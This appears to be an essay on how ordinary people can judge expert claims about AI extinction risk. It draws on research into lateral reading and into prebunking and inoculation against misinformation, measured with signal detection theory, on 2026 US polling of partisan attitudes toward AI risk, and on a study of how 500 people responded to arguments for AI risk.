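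Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that other prominent researchers backed the warning. One of them, Paul Christiano, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independently they reached their views, but a newspaper reader can't easily find out how independent they were.

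Ignoring everyone who works for an AI company would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know most about how current systems behave. Other biases would remain, and Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect than one that comes from a person's pay. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and people who think the fears are silly are more likely to work on building it. As a result, the experts in each group can look to outsiders as if they reached the same view independently.

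### Track records and their limits

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence available to a novice. Predicting today that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130 takes special knowledge, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if onlookers have no idea how the predictions are made.

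Some AI forecasts can be checked the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for AI's scores on tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Their success is some reason to listen to them on how fast AI will improve, which bears on Carlsmith's first premise. It is much weaker evidence about whether advanced systems will seek power, and forecasters with good records on other subjects disagree about that.

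Waiting wouldn't show which expert to trust either. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and another at 0.1%. If there is no catastrophe by then, the first will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 99.9%, so it would barely favour the second expert. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the first, but it would come too late to help anyone choose whom to trust.

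### Teaching people to check a source

Teachers have had some success with a simpler version of the skill called lateral reading, in which people judge a source by leaving it and checking what others say about it. Researchers developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers, who paid almost no attention to the content of an unfamiliar online article and went straight to other websites to look up its author and publisher.

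Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled studies of lateral reading and other ways of teaching people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person at about the 66th percentile of untrained people. This is somewhat larger than the 0.30 that Abrami's team found for critical thinking courses, though the tests were different.

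| Results included | Effect size (*g*) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.42 | 246 |
| Lateral reading courses | 0.55 | 43 |
| Tests of how people search | 0.51 | 49 |
| Tests of whether people judge credibility correctly | 0.29 | 77 |
| Training at universities | 0.49 | 65 |
| Training in schools | 0.42 | 167 |
| Training in informal settings | 0.31 | 14 |

Effects varied widely around this average. Fendt and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval of −0.33 to 1.17, which estimates where the effect would fall in a similar new study. At the bottom of that range, the average trained person would score at the 37th percentile of untrained people, and at the top, at the 88th. If the effects follow a bell curve, the training would do harm in about 13% of new studies. The organisers of a new course can expect it to help, but they'd be wise to test it.

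The true average may also be lower. A correction for missing small studies reduced it to 0.36. Fendt and colleagues concluded that publication bias was unlikely, but one of their own checks suggests that some disappointing results were never published. About 51% of the results were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% across all the research done, published or not.

The lower rows of the table matter most for a public campaign. People improved more at searching than at reaching the right verdict, and gains were smaller when training took place outside schools and universities, as it would for most adults. But lateral reading can be taught quickly. Fendt and colleagues cite an earlier study that did so successfully in 15 minutes.

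Judging sources works best when they differ greatly in quality. In one test in the collection, people rated three credible sources and three untrustworthy ones, so the researchers could mark the answers. Suppose a reader finds a website on which an unfamiliar institute declares AI perfectly safe. If a quick search reveals that a lobbying firm for AI companies runs the site, the reader has learned something important without assessing any arguments. But searching for Hinton and Mitchell only confirms that both are serious scientists. The reader can find opinions on other websites about which of them is right about the danger, but those opinions conflict too, and the people who wrote them are often parties to the dispute.

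Checking sources can still reveal interests, such as the tie between Swoboda's critique of sceptical arguments and the Future of Life Institute. That tie is a good reason to read the critique more carefully, but people have to read it to learn whether its replies to the sceptics succeed.

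## Are opinions on AI risk already divided by party?

Kahan's theory predicts trouble only if opinions on AI risk become a sign of political loyalty, as opinions on climate change have in the United States. In September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and President Trump dismissed their warnings. In the burst of polls that followed, majorities in both parties were worried. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question.

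### What both parties want

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

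Human control is easy to favour when a poll question mentions no drawbacks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, did mention one, and found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 9% were opposed, which is too few for the proposal to divide the country by party.

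In the same poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Such answers aren't probability estimates, since someone who puts the risk at 1% may still be very concerned. They also don't show that people accept Carlsmith's argument about systems that seek power, since 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

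### How much an answer reveals about a person

Other polls give results by party. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, and 76% put safety ahead of innovation.

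YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 45% of independents called the risks of AI very serious in a poll for the Economist on 18 to 21 September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Chance that someone who gives this answer is a Democrat |
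|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 52% |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | Politico | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| AI is good enough, and development should pause | Politico | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 58% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 77% | 53% | 59% |
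| The risks of AI are very serious | Economist/YouGov | 53% | 29% | 65% |
| Disapprove of Trump as president | *Trump and AI* | 95% | 23% | 81% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI* | 86% | 18% | 83% |

The Politico rows compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Trump. The last column measures how well an opinion predicts a person's party. Suppose a room contains equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and someone picked at random says that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The chance that this person is a Democrat is 70 ÷ (70 + 60), or 54%. It would be 50% if the opinion were equally common in both parties.

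By this measure, worry about AI predicted a person's party poorly in the autumn of 2026, when the parties disagreed much more about Trump than about AI. Someone who feared that AI could destroy humanity was almost as likely to have voted for Trump as for Harris. But disapproval of Trump's handling of AI predicted a person's party about as well as disapproval of Trump in general.

The widest gap on AI itself comes from the question with the strongest wording. Both of YouGov's figures leave out people who consider the risks serious but not very serious, so the gap may partly reflect how strongly people feel. "AI risks" can also include harms other than catastrophe. Democrats in the AP-NORC poll cared more than Republicans about AI's environmental harm, and people thinking of that harm could call the risks very serious without having considered extinction.

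The ten-point gap on extinction between the two candidates' voters in the Politico poll is small enough for sampling error to matter. If the poll sampled about 650 voters for each candidate, the gap would have a margin of error of about five points either way.

### When the gap opened

YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November, YouGov found 43% among 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024.

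Worry about AI was drifting down before it rose among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Conservatives are about as worried as they were three years ago, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the identity view, in which they hear Trump play down the danger and stop worrying. Their worry might have risen too if Trump had taken the warnings seriously, but a poll can't show what people would have thought under a different president.

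The division seems to be recent, though it started before the argument about a slowdown in September. Clearer Thinking surveyed Americans in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI. That measure combined 16 worries, so it could have hidden a gap on one of them. In an NBC News poll from late February and early March 2026, reported by The Greek Courier (2026), 56% of Democrats viewed AI negatively and 20% positively, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each.

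Republicans may have become less likely to think AI is developing too fast. In an Economist poll from 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the Democratic figure was almost the same, but the Republican figure was 14 points lower. That drop would fit with Republicans following Trump, who opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. But the two organisations recruit their samples differently, and 8% of AP-NORC's sample thought AI was developing too slowly, compared with 2% of YouGov's, so some of the apparent shift may come from the change of pollster. YouGov's figures on extinction are a better guide to the trend because they come from one pollster, and they show no such shift among conservatives.

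British polls give some idea of how worry about AI develops outside American party politics. In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to name up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% named robots or AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a widely reported warning from AI experts, that figure rose by 10 points. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after another series of warnings. So publicity can probably raise worry without prompting from Trump or the Democrats, although these figures don't show whether Labour and Conservative voters responded differently.

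### Neither party owns the issue

An opinion can only signal loyalty to a party if people know what the party thinks. Many voters don't know what the parties think about AI, or don't like what they hear. Each party has led in a recent poll on AI, but neither lead means much. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll from September in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. In April, Fox News (2026) had found 51% of 1,001 registered voters choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans.

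When polls let people reject both parties on AI, many do. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. The Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI. On crime, by contrast, 43% agreed with the Republicans and 29% with the Democrats. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

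Republican voters also seem unsure where their leader stands on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, while none were unsure whether they approved of him as president. Asked whether Trump cared more about innovation or safety in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. Some of the 28% may have assumed that a president they like agrees with them.

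People who know Trump's position on AI don't always share it. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow.

This could change quickly. The Argument compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. If a serious accident or a hard-fought bill forces the parties to take clear positions on AI, their supporters may divide along the same lines.

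### Reasons for a gap besides loyalty

People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about what to do. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 44% wanted a pause. For example, two voters might both put the risk at 10%. One might oppose an American pause because they think China would use it to get ahead, leaving the danger just as great. The other might support a pause because they think China would agree to stop too.

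Concern about China seems to account for much of the disagreement over policy. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

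The wording of poll questions matters here too. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. "Careful" sounds sensible, and choosing it didn't require voters to accept falling behind. A Politico poll that did raise that possibility found no such consensus.

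Democrats and Republicans also hear about AI from different people. A Republican may have heard Trump dismiss the danger. A Democrat may have heard Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wants to "pump the brakes" until rules are in place (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Neither voter can check the technical claims, so both rely on a politician who has seemed trustworthy on other subjects. That may be a poor way to learn about AI, but it differs from rejecting good evidence to keep friends' approval.

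The company heads who issue the warnings are a possible alternative source, but 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's sample thought that leaders who warn of human extinction believe it, while 26% put the warnings down to marketing. People can reasonably think a leader is sincere and still not rely on that leader's judgment.

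A third possibility is that people who distrust the president expect worse outcomes from AI, because the danger depends partly on how well the government oversees it. In 2023, under Joe Biden, conservatives were three points more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. Under Trump, liberals are 17 points more worried. If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow or reverse when a Democrat next takes office.

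### What would show that identity is at work

More specifically, Kahan's theory predicts that the gap between the parties should be widest among the people who know most. In existing polls, people who are more familiar with AI tend to be more worried about it. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall.

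These figures combine the parties, so they don't measure the gap between them. A poll that separated the parties would also need to test people's knowledge of how AI works, since those who claim to know a great deal may overestimate their knowledge. Even if the gap did grow with knowledge, as Drummond and Fischhoff found for climate change, the cause would still be unknown.

An experiment could isolate the effect of those leaders. Researchers would show everyone the same statement playing down AI risk, but randomly vary whether they attributed it to Trump, a leading Democrat, or nobody. If Republicans worried less after reading Trump's name, his opinion would have changed theirs. That wouldn't show that they were protecting their identity, because they might have been deferring to someone they trust.

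Thaler's method could help separate trust from wishful thinking. Participants might estimate the share of AI researchers who favour a slowdown, then judge whether to believe a message from an unknown source saying the true share is higher or lower than they guessed. Republicans who believed "lower" more readily than "higher", and Democrats who did the reverse, would be favouring the answer that suits their side.

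## Does prebunking improve judgment or only raise suspicion?

Politicians and company heads make claims about AI that few voters can check, and fact-checkers usually respond only after a claim has spread. Prebunking warns people about misleading claims or techniques, with examples, before they meet them. A prebunking message can be a 19-second advert, so it suits a mass campaign much better than a course does. But it may just make people trust everything less, without helping them tell good claims from bad.

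### A warning, a weak example and a refutation

Most prebunking follows inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. McGuire thought a weakened argument could prepare the mind for a real one, much as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the body. A prebunking message warns people that someone will try to mislead them, gives an example too weak to persuade anyone, and explains what is wrong with it. For example, one Instagram advert warned viewers about emotional manipulation and showed them the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". The warning has to make people feel that their view is open to attack. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* treats this sense of threat as what separates inoculation from ordinary media literacy lessons.

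Some prebunking messages target a single claim. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested one about climate change in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Participants estimated what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists don't agree. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among people who read the petition without the inoculation message, and rose from 85% to 92% among those who read the message first.

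Other messages teach people to recognise a technique, whatever the subject. In the online game Bad News, played more than a million times, players build a following by spreading misinformation and learn six tricks, including conspiracy theories, emotional language and attacks on opponents' credibility. Someone who has learned to spot a trick might notice it in a claim the game's designers never saw. Teachers of general reasoning skills hope for the same result but have often found it hard to achieve.

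### Catching more falsehoods without knowing more

Suppose that before training, people flag 70% of false news items as false and wrongly flag 30% of true ones. Afterwards, they flag 80% of the false items and 42% of the true ones. A researcher who looked only at the false items would conclude that the training worked, even though it also made people more likely to flag true ones.

Signal detection theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who wants to miss fewer enemy planes can get better at reading the screen or can sound the alarm at fainter blips. The second method catches more planes but also causes more false alarms.

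Signal detection theory assumes that a person finds each news item suspicious to some degree and flags any item above a certain threshold. False items tend to seem more suspicious than true ones, but the two overlap a lot. Discernment, written d′ ("d prime"), is the difference in suspicion between the average false item and the average true item, measured in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the person sets the threshold.

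To calculate d′, researchers convert each percentage into a z-score, which is its position on a bell curve. The z-score of 50% is 0, that of 70% is 0.524 and that of 30% is −0.524. The formula is:

d′ = z(share of false items flagged) − z(share of true items flagged)

d′ is 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05 before the training and 0.842 − (−0.202) = 1.04 afterwards, so discernment hasn't changed, apart from rounding. People have lowered their threshold for flagging by about a third of a standard deviation, so they now flag more of everything.

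| Group | False items flagged | True items flagged | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 |
| After training | 80% | 42% | 38 points | 1.04 |
| A more trusting group | 50% | 15% | 35 points | 1.04 |

Subtracting one percentage from the other can also be misleading. If a course made the trusting group in the last row as suspicious as the group in the first row, the gap would grow from 35 points to 40 even though discernment had not really changed. In 2024, Higham and his colleagues made a similar criticism of studies that compare average ratings of true and false items.

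Extra suspicion does the most harm when most of what people read is true. Suppose 10 of 100 news items are false. Before the training, people miss 3 of the false items and wrongly flag 27 true ones, making 30 mistakes. Afterwards, they miss 2 and wrongly flag about 38, making about 40 mistakes. People also already lean towards doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled data from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that participants were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

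### Conflicting analyses

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), the main challenge to prebunking, reanalysed supporters' own data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about Covid-19. It measured discernment as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%, and a d′ of 1.05 corresponds to about 77%. Its suspicion score runs from −1, for someone who rates everything as true, to 1, for someone who rates everything as false.

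| Group | People | Discernment before | Discernment after | Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, large online study | 13,564 | 88% | 91% | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, smaller experiment | 54 | 74% | 77% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Tetris, same experiment | 56 | 71% | 71% | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Go Viral!, experiment | 151 | 86% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Tetris, same experiment | 235 | 84% | 86% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

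Across all the data, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suspicion rose by 0.57 standard deviations among the players and by 0.16 in the comparison groups. The large online study found slightly better discernment, but it had no comparison group and only two true headlines. Both came from major news events, so most players already trusted them. Doubt had more room to grow about the false headlines, which the researchers had invented.

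The evidence that the games raise suspicion is stronger than the evidence that they don't improve discernment. The reanalysis estimated a difference in discernment of 0.08, with an uncertainty range of about −0.2 to 0.4, so it doesn't rule out a useful gain.

Supporters of inoculation replied with much more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discernment without making participants more suspicious or more trusting overall.

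A third team reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. This method compares several treatments at once, including some that no experiment has tested side by side. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call information false, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people improved discernment without raising suspicion, which suggests that many participants could already do better but had little reason to try.

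Two other meta-analyses are more favourable but harder to interpret. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that inoculation improved discernment by 0.20 standard deviations and raised belief in true information. However, it calculated discernment by subtracting scores, the method Higham criticises. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) also raised serious concerns about the analysis, and the journal has since published a corrected version of the meta-analysis. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* reports a much larger gain of 0.76 from 49 experiments on media literacy teaching, with better results from several sessions than from one.

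### Why the results differ

Simchon's team and its critics all used signal detection theory, so the choice of statistic can't explain why they disagree. However, they analysed different experiments: Modirrousta-Galian and Higham covered two games, while Simchon's team included videos. The network meta-analysis covered participants in at least seven kinds of treatment, so its conclusion about inoculation comes from only part of its data.

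The choice of test items may matter more. The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 of Simchon's experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. More experiments like these wouldn't remove a flaw they all share. For example, if the false items contain unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, training people to notice those signs would raise their scores without helping them much with ordinary news. Stafford doesn't know of any such flaw, and the new analysis made him more inclined to think inoculation works.

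Some of the group's experiments do match the test closely to the lesson. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made 90-second videos about five manipulation techniques, such as false dichotomies and personal attacks. Participants then judged made-up posts, some of which used the technique from the video. The manipulative posts weren't always false, so the experiments tested whether people could spot manipulation rather than falsehood. Participants became 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations better at recognising the technique, but only 0.10 to 0.32 better at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

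Small sets of headlines can also produce a false result. In an Indian study of 1,002 people, discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations after they played Bad News. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discernment was 73% before the game and 72% after. But this study had no comparison group, used only two true headlines in each set, and was too small to detect a slight improvement.

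These results make it likely that prebunking helps people recognise the tricks it teaches, at least in examples written to display them. It is much less clear that it improves their judgment of what is true.

### Trials on social media

People scrolling through a feed have to notice a trick without being told to look for it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,832 participants on a simulated social media site. Some of them watched Roozenbeek's video about emotional manipulation partway through the feed.

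The video had almost no effect on whether people liked or shared emotional posts when the feed contained real tweets. It also didn't reduce sharing when the feed contained made-up posts with a variety of manipulation techniques. Sharing fell only when every made-up post was either an example of emotional manipulation or a neutral version of one. The transfer problem therefore appeared again, even though participants had watched the video only minutes earlier.

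Some evidence is positive. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reports a British experiment with 2,430 people in which inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation on a simulated platform. This doesn't by itself show better discernment, because people who had become warier of everything would also engage with misinformation less.

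Two campaigns have tested inoculation on real platforms. In one, Roozenbeek's team ran two of its videos as YouTube adverts, and about 967,000 people watched a video. Within a day, some viewers were shown a headline and asked to pick the technique it used from four options. One headline used a false dichotomy, implying that people had to choose between better schools and less street crime. Across 22,632 responses, viewers did slightly better than people who hadn't seen the adverts. The effect size was 0.09, just below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. If about half of people would otherwise answer correctly, that is a gain of four or five percentage points.

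The Instagram advert about yoga seemed to do much better. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a campaign aimed at 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. In a later poll, 59.6% of the advert group recognised emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38.2% of the comparison group. However, only about 1% of users responded to the poll, and the platform didn't allow full random assignment. The researchers also polled only people who had watched at least half of the advert, who may have been more interested in the subject to begin with.

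Both campaigns tested people only on manipulative headlines. An Instagram user who had become suspicious of everything would have passed, and a YouTube viewer could have done well by choosing the technique the advert had just named. The results show that a short advert can change people's answers, but they can't show that discernment improved, because the tests included no neutral headlines.

### How long the effects last

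Most people won't meet a misleading claim minutes after a lesson. Maertens and colleagues followed participants for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 people in total. The effect of the climate message fell from 0.74 standard deviations at first to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The game Bad News began with a similar effect of 0.78, but after nine days it fell to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. Videos could still have an effect after a month.

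Memory of the message best predicted how long its effect lasted. People who read the climate message twice remembered it better, and the effect after 29 days was 0.48 instead of 0.28, although that difference could be due to chance. The figures for Bad News measure how unreliable people found misleading items, so some of the effect that faded may have been suspicion.

On Instagram, the gap between the two groups was still 22 points five months later. The second poll probably reached different people from the first, and fewer of them had seen the advert. If the most interested viewers were also the most likely to answer, the lesson's effect would seem to last longer than it did.

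### Persuasion is not proof of falsehood

Training people to spot manipulation techniques could easily teach them that any emotional message is a lie. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to prevent this by adding a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to different briefings or none. The full briefing described 13 kinds of persuasion strategy, gave participants practice in identifying them, and included the reminder. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7.

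The full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, too little to rule out chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about subjects that participants called unfamiliar, and the evidence for this effect was somewhat stronger. Participants believed true claims almost equally whichever briefing they had received. However, they reported their familiarity only after the briefing. More people also dropped out of the groups that had to study the strategies, so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

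In a related test on AI models, teaching Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about the strategies without the reminder lowered its belief in true claims but not in false ones. Adding the reminder reversed the drop. The team found no such drop in people who learned the strategies without the reminder, but including it takes only a sentence.

People judging arguments about AI risk especially need to know that a claim can appeal to authority or fear and still be true. For its briefing, Guo's team analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and found appeals to authority in about 65% of them and appeals to fear in 30%. A warning from Geoffrey Hinton that AI could cause human extinction makes both appeals, whether or not he is right. Van der Linden and colleagues also accept that a message can be emotional without being fallacious. Seabrooke and colleagues similarly point out that reputable newspapers have published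 highly polarised coverage, so polarisation, one of the techniques in Bad News, may not be a good sign of falsehood even in ordinary news.

### Superintelligence and misinformation

In 2018, before most of these trials, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute proposed a campaign against false claims about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more intelligent than humans in all major domains. He argued in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* that it is better to prevent false beliefs because they are hard to correct once they have spread. He drew heavily on research into misinformation about global warming. His suggestions included inoculating people with advance warnings, educating prominent commentators, and building agreement among experts.

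Baum's proposal makes sense for claims that someone can check. The 2023 survey of researchers, with its median estimate of 5%, would refute an article that said no AI researcher takes extinction seriously, and also one that said most researchers expect it. A campaign could warn people about both mistakes without telling them how worried to be.

The climate message could tell readers that scientists agree about global warming, because they do. A message about AI could not claim the same agreement on the larger question of whether advanced AI will escape human control. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about it sincerely and in detail, and neither is spreading misinformation.

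Either side could still use the method against the other. An organisation that fears AI could warn people that companies will soon tell them the danger is science fiction, as tobacco companies once played down cancer. It could then present Eric Schmidt's argument that people would simply turn a dangerous AI off, and explain why it fails. A group that thinks the fears are silly could warn people that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. It could then use the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as its weak example. Each message would identify a real flaw in an argument people actually make, but would also prepare the audience to dismiss much better arguments for the same conclusion.

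Inoculation theory doesn't rule this out. McGuire wanted to explain how people resist attacks on their beliefs, and the process he described doesn't depend on whether those beliefs are true. If both campaigns succeeded, people who saw both might distrust everyone who talks about AI risk, with no better idea of which arguments are sound.

### Teaching techniques without teaching a verdict

A campaign can avoid some of this by teaching each technique with examples from both sides. "Either we build it first or China rules the world" and "either we stop now or everyone dies" are both false dichotomies. Calling worried researchers cultists and dismissing every sceptic as serving the industry are both personal attacks. People who practised on all four would have less reason to connect a technique with one conclusion.

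Even balanced lessons can mislead people about personal attacks. If a speaker works for an AI company, that is relevant to how far listeners should trust claims they can't check, though it doesn't settle whether the speaker's argument is valid. Lateral reading teaches people to look for this kind of information, so a lesson that told them to ignore every remark about a speaker's interests would undo some of that training.

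Lessons on manipulation techniques also help little with the strongest arguments. Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting all of it isn't a trick, and neither is Carlsmith's list of six premises. People could learn to recognise every technique in Bad News and still be unable to judge whether 40% is a fair figure for alignment difficulty. At best, the lessons would help them discard some poor arguments before they reach the ones that deserve their time.

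Giving people the right answer doesn't necessarily teach them to judge claims for themselves either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false claims, but no better at judging new ones later. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest practice on both true and false examples, with feedback after each, because the game Bad News spends little time on how to recognise the truth. One team added feedback exercises to the game and found that discernment improved, although the gains were very small.

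Training exercises on AI risk could use arguments that people who share the conclusion admit are weak, such as the chimpanzee analogy. A trial could randomly assign people to a prebunking message or an unrelated one, then ask them to rate strong and weak arguments from both sides. Some of the strong arguments should sound alarming and some of the weak ones calm, so that participants can't succeed by judging the tone. Researchers could then calculate d′, a measure of how well participants tell strong arguments from weak ones, separately for each side of the debate. If the message made people equally less willing to accept the chimpanzee analogy and Carlsmith's six premises, it would have turned them against one side without improving their judgment.

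## Does the public respond to the strength of AI risk arguments?

No trial seems to have trained people in reasoning and then tested them on arguments about AI risk. A few studies have measured how persuasive such arguments are by showing them to untrained members of the public and recording how much their views changed. To measure judgment, researchers also need to know whether good arguments changed people's views more than bad ones, and only one of these studies came close to checking this.

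### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

In 2024, two researchers who had written up the main arguments for AI risk wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince other people. They polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round, and reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity to extinction or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again. One of the eleven was a control. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its text was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production.

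In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. With 500 people, that means roughly 100 went up and 75 went down, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The ten real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points.

Participants rated the control the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, which AI Impacts calls "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* objected that the control was a perfectly good argument about music, and that the question didn't specify what it was supposed to be compelling for. The probability estimates avoid this problem, and on that measure the control ranked near the bottom, as a control should, with only two arguments doing less to raise the estimates.

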